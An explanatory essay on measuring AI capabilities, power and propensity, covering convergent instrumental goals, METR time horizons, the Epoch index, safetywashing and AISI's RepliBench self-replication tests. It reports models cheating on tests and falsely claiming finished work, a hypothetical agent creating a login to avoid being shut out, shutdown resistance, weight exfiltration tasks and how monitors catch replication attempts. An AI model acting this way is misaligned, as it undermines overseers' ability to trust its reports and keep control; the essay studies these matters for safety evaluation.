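# Measuring AI capabilities that serve many goals, and why power-seeking is hard to quantify

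## Capability, power and propensity as separate quantities

Some abilities help an AI system with nearly any task: planning over many steps, writing software, obtaining money or computing time, and improving other AI systems. Developers of the most advanced systems try to measure these abilities to know when a system needs stronger safeguards. Researchers also want to know whether such systems tend to gather power, which has proved much harder to quantify. Much of the difficulty comes from confusing capability (what a system can do), power (what its situation lets it bring about), and propensity (what it tends to do).

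The worry behind this work predates today's AI systems. It rests on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. Suppose a company employee tells an AI agent (a language model connected to software tools, so that it can act over many steps) to tidy the log files on a server. Log files are the records that programs keep of their own activity. Tidying the logs is the agent's final goal, so far as it has one. Finding out which files are more than 90 days old is an instrumental goal that would help with little else. Staying connected to the server until the work is finished is also instrumental, but it would help with almost any job the employee could have set. A goal that is useful as a means to most final goals is called a convergent instrumental goal.

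Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, drew up the first well-known list of them. He called them "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present in a sufficiently advanced system unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He argued that a goal-seeking system will model its own workings and improve them. It will turn its goals into a utility function, a rule that scores how desirable each outcome is, and protect that function from alteration. It will also try to act as a rational economic agent, keep itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation, illustrated the drive to keep itself from harm with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so being switched off scores very badly by its own standard. A robot capable enough to see this will act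 to prevent it, even if it has no fear of death.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which named five convergent instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people, for example, file a tax return without any urge to do so, because not filing would interfere with their other goals. He also attached conditions to each goal. Self-preservation matters to an agent whose goal extends into the future, but software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent with good expert advice may not bother to improve its own thinking. An agent that can't gather resources easily, or that has strong competitors, may find that gathering more isn't worth the effort.

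Omohundro and Bostrom disagree about rationality. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove every inconsistency in its preferences that it had the resources to remove, since an opponent could exploit any that remained. Bostrom replied, in effect, that an agent loses little by staying inconsistent if it expects to meet no such opponent or declines to bet. His version of convergence is weaker and easier to defend. Under it, one can predict that an agent will pursue these ends but not which acts it will use, so a tester who watches only for a fixed list of suspicious acts may miss others.

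Whether real systems behave this way is an empirical question. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) notes that one can imagine a system that plans well in pursuit of a bad goal yet never considers plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because training has steered it away from them. He thinks this would be hard to arrange but doesn't rule it out. As early evidence that systems do seek power, he cites a simulated game of hide and seek in which OpenAI rewarded one team for staying out of sight and the other for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, although they weren't directly rewarded for doing so. Carlsmith notes that the environment was very simple and that the experiment seems to have been aimed at producing tool use. Later researchers have formalized the convergence argument mathematically and disputed how much the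 mathematics predicts.

### One agent, two sets of permissions

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a system's capabilities as the range of tasks it can perform and how competently it performs them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it on some occasion, and evaluators can observe only performance. Suppose, though, that the employee has tried the log-tidying agent on a spare machine and is satisfied that it can write correct commands for compressing old files and for creating a new user account.

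The employee first gives the agent an ordinary account on the real server. The agent can read and compress the files in one folder, but any command to create a new account fails. Next month the employee runs the same agent with administrator rights. Now it can delete any file, stop any program and create accounts, including one it could use to log in again after the job is over. The model and its capability are the same, but its power, the range of outcomes that its situation and abilities let it bring about, is much greater.

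The rights are an affordance, meaning a tool, permission or resource that a system's surroundings give it. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a system's affordances partly determine how close it can get to the absolute limit of its capabilities. Philosophers make a similar distinction between generic and specific abilities, which *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing artificial systems for awareness, adopts. A pianist in a room without a piano has the generic ability to play but lacks the specific one. Likewise, the log agent with an ordinary account has a generic ability that it can't use without the rights.

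Equally capable models can therefore have very different amounts of power, and a weaker model with administrator rights may have more power than a stronger model without them. But a strong enough model might gain rights that nobody gave it. The line between capability and power is also less clear than the server example suggests. A language model with a calculator scores higher at arithmetic than the same model without one, and evaluators could attribute the gain to the system or to its surroundings. They can at least state which tools the system had. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing models both with and without such tools.

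That leaves the question of what the agent does with its rights. Propensity is how readily a system does something it is able to do, under given conditions. Some invented numbers show how it comes apart from capability and power:

| Set-up | Can write the commands for a new login | Can bring about a lasting login | Leaves one behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, ordinary account | Yes | No | 0 of 100 runs |
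| Model A, administrator rights | Yes | Yes | 3 of 100 runs |
| Model B, administrator rights | Yes | Yes | 0 of 100 runs |

The two zeros are evidence about different things. Model B could have left a login and didn't, which is some evidence about its propensity. When Model A had an ordinary account, it couldn't leave one, so its zero is evidence only about the permissions.

One can write the chance that a job ends with a lasting login as a product:

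P(login) = P(rights) × P(attempt, given rights) × P(success, given rights and attempt)

The first factor describes the affordance, the second the propensity, and the third mostly the capability. If a fifth of all jobs come with administrator rights, and Model A attempts a login in 4% of those and succeeds three times in four, it logs in successfully in 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.006 of all jobs, or six in a thousand. The 4% propensity applies to jobs with administrator rights and need not carry over to other situations. Carlsmith illustrates this with people, few of whom try to found a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On his account, power-seeking results from the interaction between an agent's abilities, objectives and circumstances.

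Some direct evidence supports measuring propensities separately from capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes new benchmarks for four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to give opinions beyond one's knowledge. AI systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently, in ways the researchers could predict. The researchers also predicted performance better from capabilities and propensities together than from capabilities alone. None of the four is a propensity to seek power, which is much harder to test for than a preference for red because a model has more reason to hide it.

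### The judgement inside the word "unintended"

Counting acts of power-seeking requires a definition, and Carlsmith's is the usual starting point. He defines misaligned power-seeking as active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power in ways its designers didn't intend, arising from problems with the system's objectives. He contrasts this with an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. That behaviour is harmful and misaligned, but the system isn't trying to gain or keep control. A log agent that wrongly deletes last week's records is a similar case, whereas one that gives itself a lasting login might be seeking power.

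Whether an extra login counts as power-seeking depends on things the server doesn't record. Model A, for example, created one in each of three runs. In the first, the company's handbook told administrators to keep a spare account, and the agent followed it. In the second, the agent misread its instructions and believed that the employee had asked for the account. In the third, the connection had already dropped once, and the agent created the login so that nobody could shut it out before it finished. All three leave the same entry in the system's records. Counting every login gives three, counting only the unintended ones gives two, and also excluding the misreading, which was a mistake rather than a problem with objectives, leaves one. The employee might consider even that one sensible.

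Carlsmith acknowledges that he leaves "intended" vague, and in a long footnote he lists cases where it is hard to apply. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, didn't foresee its individual moves, but at some higher level they intended it to play well. Some designers may think a system is likely to seek power against their wishes and release it anyway. Carlsmith counts the resulting behavior as unintended, and admits that this choice "isn't particularly principled". Designers may also have had no intention about a situation, such as how a robot should react to an asteroid strike. He also doesn't claim to have a rigorous way to distinguish problems with objectives from other kinds of failure.

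For an agent on a server, it is also unclear whose intentions count. The firm that trained the model, the company that runs the server and the employee who typed the request may have wanted slightly different things. The definition is still usable, but any count of power-seeking acts depends on a judgement about people's intentions, so two careful researchers can report different totals for the same runs. Researchers who have counted such acts by AI system administrators had to settle whose intentions count by fixing rules in advance.

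### Control, and what a measure has to do for it

Developers measure these quantities in order to control them. Here an ability is controlled if someone has limited the ability itself, has restricted access to it, or can notice its use and stop it. The company could choose a model that is poor at system administration. It could keep the capable model and withhold administrator rights, or grant them for an hour. Or it could grant them freely, have a monitor flag every new account, and cut the agent off when one appears. Shevlane and colleagues recommend versions of all three approaches for risky models, including training a smaller model than planned, tightly limiting network access and tools, and having systems that can quickly disable a model's actions.

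Control in this sense doesn't require the system to have good goals, but it does depend on how capable the system is. Omohundro thought barriers were a poor long-term answer because a sufficiently intelligent system with a reason to get past a barrier will treat it as a problem to solve. If he is right, a safeguard that holds for this year's model may fail for next year's, so the company needs to know whether its model is capable enough to defeat the safeguard before relying on it. A good capability measure is one the company can use to judge this.

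A useful measure has to rank cases correctly, which is hard even for capability. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that two systems that both score 99% on a test may not be equally capable if the test separates high scorers poorly. A measure of power can get the ranking wrong by counting choices without considering what they allow. An ordinary account that allows 500 harmless commands offers more choices than an account that allows ten, one of which creates new logins, but no server administrator would call the first account more powerful.

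The measure also has to predict behaviour outside the test. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a language agent that says it doesn't object to being shut down. That statement is little evidence of what the agent would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave well for that reason. Small tests can also miss rare behaviour through sampling error. If a model leaves a lasting login in one run out of a thousand, a test of 100 runs will find nothing about nine times in ten. A company that then runs the model once on each of 10,000 servers, with the same access rights, should expect about ten such logins.

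The warning also has to come early enough to act on. Developers commonly set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards, and a measure that changes only after a model has crossed the threshold comes too late. If the safeguards take three months to build, the warning has to appear at least three months before the ability does. Shevlane and colleagues suggest testing weaker models before a large training run, then testing at intervals during the run, using tasks that span a wide range of difficulty so that progress shows up before it becomes dangerous. They concede that some abilities appear only at larger scale. Others go unnoticed in models already in use. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step made it significantly better at some tasks.

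## Single scores for general capability

A developer that tests successive models needs a score that keeps rising after the models have mastered the easy tests. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, can't provide that for long, because new models eventually get nearly everything right. It also can't test all of general capability, which is ability across many kinds of task, including tasks a system was not built for. Researchers have tried to solve both problems by putting the results of many tests on one scale.

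### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures capability on a scale of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The paper's 170 tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

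The researchers had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks. They usually took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, so that if one person needed one hour and another needed four, the task counts as two hours long. Then they ran each model about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

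Here t is the task's length in human time, while h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When a task's length equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted probability of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted probability is 80%.

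Any two points fix the curve. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, a gap of about 3.4 doublings. The odds of success are one to one at 50% and four to one at 80%, so the natural logarithm of the odds changes by 1.39 over those doublings, or about 0.4 per doubling. In plainer terms, each time a task gets twice as long, the model's odds of completing it fall by about a third. The rest of the curve follows:

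| Human time for the task | Chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 11% |

The top and bottom rows are extrapolations and deserve little trust. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The bottom row still matters for decisions about safeguards, because a model that fails at most month-long projects might succeed at one in nine, and a single success at a dangerous project may be enough to cause harm.

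The slope also varies between models. For the models Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was nearly eleven times shorter. A model with the same 50% horizon of 289 minutes but a fivefold gap would have an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, about twice that of Opus 4.5. A chart of 50% horizons alone would show the two models as equal.

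A 50% horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated web page of results, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decided most of these outcomes.

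The human times are uncertain too. The people who set them were skilled but new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, so a two-hour task is best understood as one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. The researchers also counted only successful human attempts, which tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are and so understate what the models can do.

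Most of these errors affect all models in the same direction, so Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single value. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, it kept the old estimates for the earliest models and found a similar doubling time of 196 days over the whole period. Growth since 2024 looks faster.

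The larger set is already running out of hard tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To place a model at 40 hours, METR would need many tasks of about that length and would have to pay people to spend a working week on each.

### Cheating as a source of measurement error

METR's next estimate had a different problem. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same standard tools. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to get a better result than the model would earn by solving the task as intended. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate then depended on how METR scored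 those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest and lowest estimates differ by at least four and a half doublings, or about two and a half years of progress at the long-run rate. Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at nearly seven full-time working weeks.

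Each way of scoring a run in which the model takes a shortcut has a fault. The model might have been able to do the work honestly, so counting the run as a failure can make it look less capable than it is. Counting the run as a success gives credit for the wrong skill, although a model that is good at exploiting its surroundings can still do harm. When METR left such runs out, it lost all its data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval stretches to more than five working years.

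Cheating is a propensity, and here it changed a capability score. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different time horizon if the prompt changed. Evaluation awareness adds a related uncertainty, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

METR still had to judge the risk, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That may well be right, but OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

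### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, doesn't need people to time each task. It infers the difficulty of a test from the results of the models that took it. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and the method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. With a slope α for each benchmark, the expected score is:

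expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

This is the same kind of curve as METR's, with an inferred difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. Epoch AI explains that a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models score badly on it. Each estimate depends on the other, but a computer can solve for both at once if the results overlap. If models A and B took one benchmark, and B and C took another, then B's two scores link A to C even though A and C never took the same test.

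Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 155, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with an index of 150 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 38% on the hard one, while a model with an index of 167 should score 98% and 77%. The easy benchmark barely separates these models but the hard one clearly does, so an index that spans both can keep rising after the easy benchmark stops being useful.

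Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8, and its September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra puts that model at 167. Astra is therefore almost as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the gap doesn't show how much more useful or dangerous Astra is. Epoch calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it back into expected benchmark scores.

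The index is better suited to following the field over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, uses the method to make simple forecasts and to detect sudden accelerations, such as those that might follow if AI systems took over much of AI research. But one model's score can depend on how other models did. Kwa and colleagues cite this as a reason to use human completion times instead, which let them calculate each model's horizon separately.

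### Safety benchmarks that track capability

An earlier single score comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which used it to test whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety measure anything besides general capability. The score's values are now of historical interest because the models are old, but it exposed a problem that remains.

One capabilities score comes from the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each benchmark is rescaled so that the models' average is 0 and their variance is 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most across the models. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capabilities score. For example, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85, and the far smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

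The component accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Among 27 base models, which had not been through the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant, a separate analysis put the figure at 78.3%. A short calculation suggests that these high percentages mostly reflect a tendency for models good at one of these tests to be good at the others. If 12 benchmarks are entirely uncorrelated, the best weighted sum captures a twelfth of the variation, and if every pair has the same correlation r, it captures (1 + 11r)/12. Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks for chat models, which gives 70%, close to the 70.8% found. The tests could be correlated because they share one ability, or because developers who spent more on training improved many separate abilities together.

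Next, the researchers reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, then calculated how well the models' ranking on each safety benchmark agreed with their ranking by capabilities score. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
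|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A developer could score higher on ETHICS by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The larger model would know more about what people consider wrong, but it might not be more disposed to avoid it.

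A small difference in formula can decide which group a benchmark falls into. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it adds to the calibration error a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model can therefore improve its Brier score without becoming better calibrated.

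The negative figure for MACHIAVELLI means that more capable models tended to score as more power-seeking in the games. The correlation doesn't show whether they were more willing to seek power or better at getting it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark with random scores, for example, would be unrelated to capability but useless for safety.

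### Ability profiles

A single score also combines the difficulty of the tasks a system can do with how evenly it does them. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) proposed treating these as separate quantities, capability and generality. Suppose two systems take a test of 100 tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. The first passes every task in the five easiest levels and none above. The second passes half the tasks at every level. Both score 50%, but the first is general up to a limit, while the second fails half of the easiest tasks and passes half of the hardest. A developer worried about one very difficult and dangerous ability has more reason to worry about the second.

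The slope of METR's curve partly reflects how even a system's abilities are, since uneven abilities would make the curve flatter. But a curve can also be flat because the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how difficult it is for models, and the slope alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replace the single score with a profile. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing how much of one thing a question demands, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how much material a question contains and how unusual it is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions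 from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings, and the researchers checked a sample against human judgement.

Then they ran 15 language models on the questions, plotted how each model's success changed as the demand on each scale rose, and derived an ability level from each curve. Their paper gives the example of a system with levels (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities and a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system should fail because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. If we add a system with levels (2, 4, 1, 2), it should succeed. Both systems have the same average level, so that average could not predict both results.

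The profiles also showed what had improved, which a single score would have hidden. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that work through a problem in writing before answering did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, at inferring what other people think.

To test prediction, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to estimate, from the demand levels alone, whether a model would answer a given question correctly. It did better than programs that used the text of the question, with the clearest advantage on tasks and benchmarks it wasn't trained on. This is important because developers want to use capability measures on new tasks. An average score is a much weaker predictor. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics benchmark, but that figure doesn't show which problems it will miss, even when one is plainly easy and another very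 hard.

Other researchers have begun to reuse the scales. *Scales++* (2025) aims to reduce the amount of testing needed by choosing a small subset of questions. It uses 16 of the dimensions and has GPT-4o assign the ratings. Profiles still depend on which abilities someone chooses to list. None of the 18 scales measures the ability to obtain resources or keep access to a computer system, though several of the listed abilities would help with both.

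As the scale for amount of material shows, a task can be longer and harder without requiring more ability, which weakens both length and difficulty as measures. Ten simple sums in one question are harder to get entirely right than one sum, but they need no more mathematical ability. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. METR tries to avoid this problem by excluding work that splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a single thousand-hour task. But even within a single project, a longer task gives a model more chances to make careless mistakes, so a longer time horizon may come from making fewer of them as much as from deeper understanding.

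### Whether a high score means usefulness for many goals

A score meant to capture usefulness for many goals would give more weight to abilities that serve more goals, but none of these scores does that. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks has four times the weight of a single unrelated task. This limits the influence of large families, but a family's weight still depends on how many tasks the test designers wrote for it. Principal component analysis bases the weights on how the models' results vary together, so a test on which every model did equally well would add nothing, even if the ability behind it helped with every goal.

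The difference can reverse a ranking. Imagine a test with eight tasks on writing code for graphics processors and two on obtaining extra computing time. Model X passes only the eight coding tasks and scores 80%. Model Y passes half the coding tasks and both of the others, and scores 60%. Suppose that of 100 goals people might give a system, 10 require the code, 50 require extra computing time, and 40 require neither. X has the means for 10 of the 60 goals that require one or the other, and Y has the means for 55 (all 50 that require computing time and half of the 10 that require code).

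These numbers are invented for illustration, and real abilities are less separate. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. An AI system that can plan and debug a long software project also has skills that would help with most other goals. A large rise in the time horizon is therefore some evidence of greater instrumental usefulness. This evidence is weakest for gathering resources against competitors, where it is most needed. That activity involves other autonomous agents, careful use of scarce resources, and penalties for single mistakes. The first was absent from METR's original tasks, and few of the tasks included either of the others.

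Kwa and colleagues checked part of this by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including scarce resources and changing surroundings. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points beyond what task length would predict. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which suggests the trend isn't confined to tidy work. But the average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

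METR doesn't rely on the horizon alone. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and judged the model a low-risk step up from GPT-5 for automating AI research and for copying itself beyond anyone's control. That judgment also relied on the model having no important changes in affordances, architecture or training incentives. An unexpectedly high horizon can show that a model needs closer tests of specific abilities, but a moderate horizon is a weak reason to skip them.

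### Whether publishing scores speeds up progress

Some people object to publishing capability scores because it may hasten what the testers fear. Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark as an implicit competition between developers and note that popular benchmarks affect where funding and effort go. A single number is especially easy to compete on. A company can put it in an announcement, and an investor who sees task length double every seven months has a reason to fund the next model. A good test also gives engineers something to improve against, whatever its designers intended.

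The main reply is that developers will test their own models anyway, because they can't improve or sell them otherwise. If outside testers stopped publishing, the companies would still know how capable their models were, but regulators and independent researchers would know less. Many leading developers have also committed to basing safeguards on measured capabilities, and outsiders need their own measurements to check whether they do. The size of the effect on investment is hard to establish because spending, capability and public attention have risen together.

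This reply is a stronger argument for testing than for publishing every detail. METR withholds the content of most of its tasks so that developers don't train on them, deliberately or by accident. A tester could go further and announce only whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, which would give rival companies less to compete on. But outsiders could then no longer follow the trend and see a threshold coming while there was still time to build safeguards.

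## Tests of self-replication, resource acquisition and AI research

Testers can also directly test a few abilities that would serve almost any goal. Three of the goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed have fairly concrete counterparts in today's systems. An AI system could keep itself running by copying itself to computers that its developer doesn't control. It could acquire resources by earning money or renting computing time, and it could improve its successors, if not itself, by doing AI research.

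### RepliBench and its four components

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built RepliBench, a benchmark that measures self-replication, including the ability to obtain the money and computing time it requires. To copy itself, a language model has to get its weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) onto another computer and run there. The researchers worked backwards from that outcome, according to *RepliBench*, AISI's post introducing the benchmark. They adapted fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure, ask what would have to happen for it to occur, and then ask the same about each answer. This gave them four abilities, which they kept splitting until they had 20 families of tasks small enough to test.

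| Ability | Example of a task | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a set of weights from a protected server | Models struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider | Models did well, but all failed an identity check |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up a working copy on another machine, which must then do the same | Models struggled |
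| Persistence | Coordinate a network of machines to a fixed specification | Models struggled to build lasting set-ups from scratch |

The researchers tested seven models in sealed environments, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. They reported a score called pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 when only the hardest variants counted. If every attempt at a task has the same chance p of success, then:

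pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

This reaches one half when p is about 6.7%, so a model that fails 14 times out of 15 can still score about 50%. Whether that is too generous depends on whether the model can try again after a failure. A model that makes a mistake while renting a server can resubmit the form, but one that sets off an alarm while copying its weights may not get another attempt.

Models did best with clear interfaces designed for the task, such as a cloud provider's website or a cryptocurrency wallet. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. The identity check required a photograph and a matching document, and no model could fake them well enough to pass. AISI concluded that such checks would keep models out of the traditional financial system unless a person helped them.

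AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures are average success rates over ten attempts per task. This is stricter than pass@10, which counts one success in ten attempts as a full success, where the average is 10%. AISI still considered models unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and although the best models did well at the early stages (obtaining money and computing time), they were still weak at the later ones.

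The 60% figure could also be too low. AISI often doesn't give models as much computing power or as carefully designed tools as a determined user might. When it spent two weeks improving the software around one model, the model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The 60% figure is also more than a year old. The time horizons METR measures for AI models have grown several-fold since then, so today's best models would probably do better on at least some of the components.

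Some failures had little to do with ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without having done anything, skip parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious, or notice that the environment was simulated and refuse to continue. A low score can therefore reflect a model's propensities as well as its capability. AISI later used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for models reasoning about underperforming on purpose. The monitor found none, although it could have missed a model that didn't write its reasoning down.

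That problem may be getting worse. METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, includes a November 2026 study in which AI agents explored 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. A model could easily take a replication task for a test of good behaviour, and it may then refuse and appear less capable than it is.

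AISI tells the models to attempt these tasks, so a high score shows only that a model can do them when asked. At the end of 2025, AISI had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate itself spontaneously.

### Why ten passes don't make a chain

AISI concludes from its results that if a model can't do all of the tasks, it probably can't replicate itself, at least by the routes in AISI's fault tree. But a model that can do every task separately may still be unable to do them in sequence.

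Suppose replication takes ten steps, a model completes each one 90% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With 20 steps, it would be about 12%.

Retries change the result a great deal. If the model can try each step twice, it fails a step only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. Its chance of completing the chain is then 0.99^10, or about 90%.

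| What happens after a failed try | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt ends | 90% | 35% |
| One retry | 99% | 90% |
| Two retries | 99.9% | 99% |
| Unlimited retries, but someone notices half of the failures and ends the attempt | 94.7% | 58% |

The bottom row adds a monitor that catches only half of the failed tries and never notices a successful step. Even this monitor reduces the model's chance of finishing from near certainty to 58%. A monitor therefore helps more against a model that often fails than against one that gets each step right on the first try.

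Retries help only when failures are a matter of luck. A model might complete nine of the steps every time but never pass the tenth, an identity check. Its average score is 90%, but it will never complete the chain, however often it tries. Another model might fail every step in one run out of ten and complete every step in the other nine. It also averages 90%, but it completes the chain 90% of the time. An average of 90% over ten steps is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 90% without retries. To narrow that range, testers have to run the whole chain, or at least find out which steps fail together.

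AISI has seen this gap between single steps and whole tasks in other fields. In biology, models could find DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to complete a whole design, for example by putting the sequences in the wrong order. Its cybersecurity tests include a simulated network with nine stages for a model to get through. Models increasingly managed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom managed the other two, even when AISI scored each stage separately.

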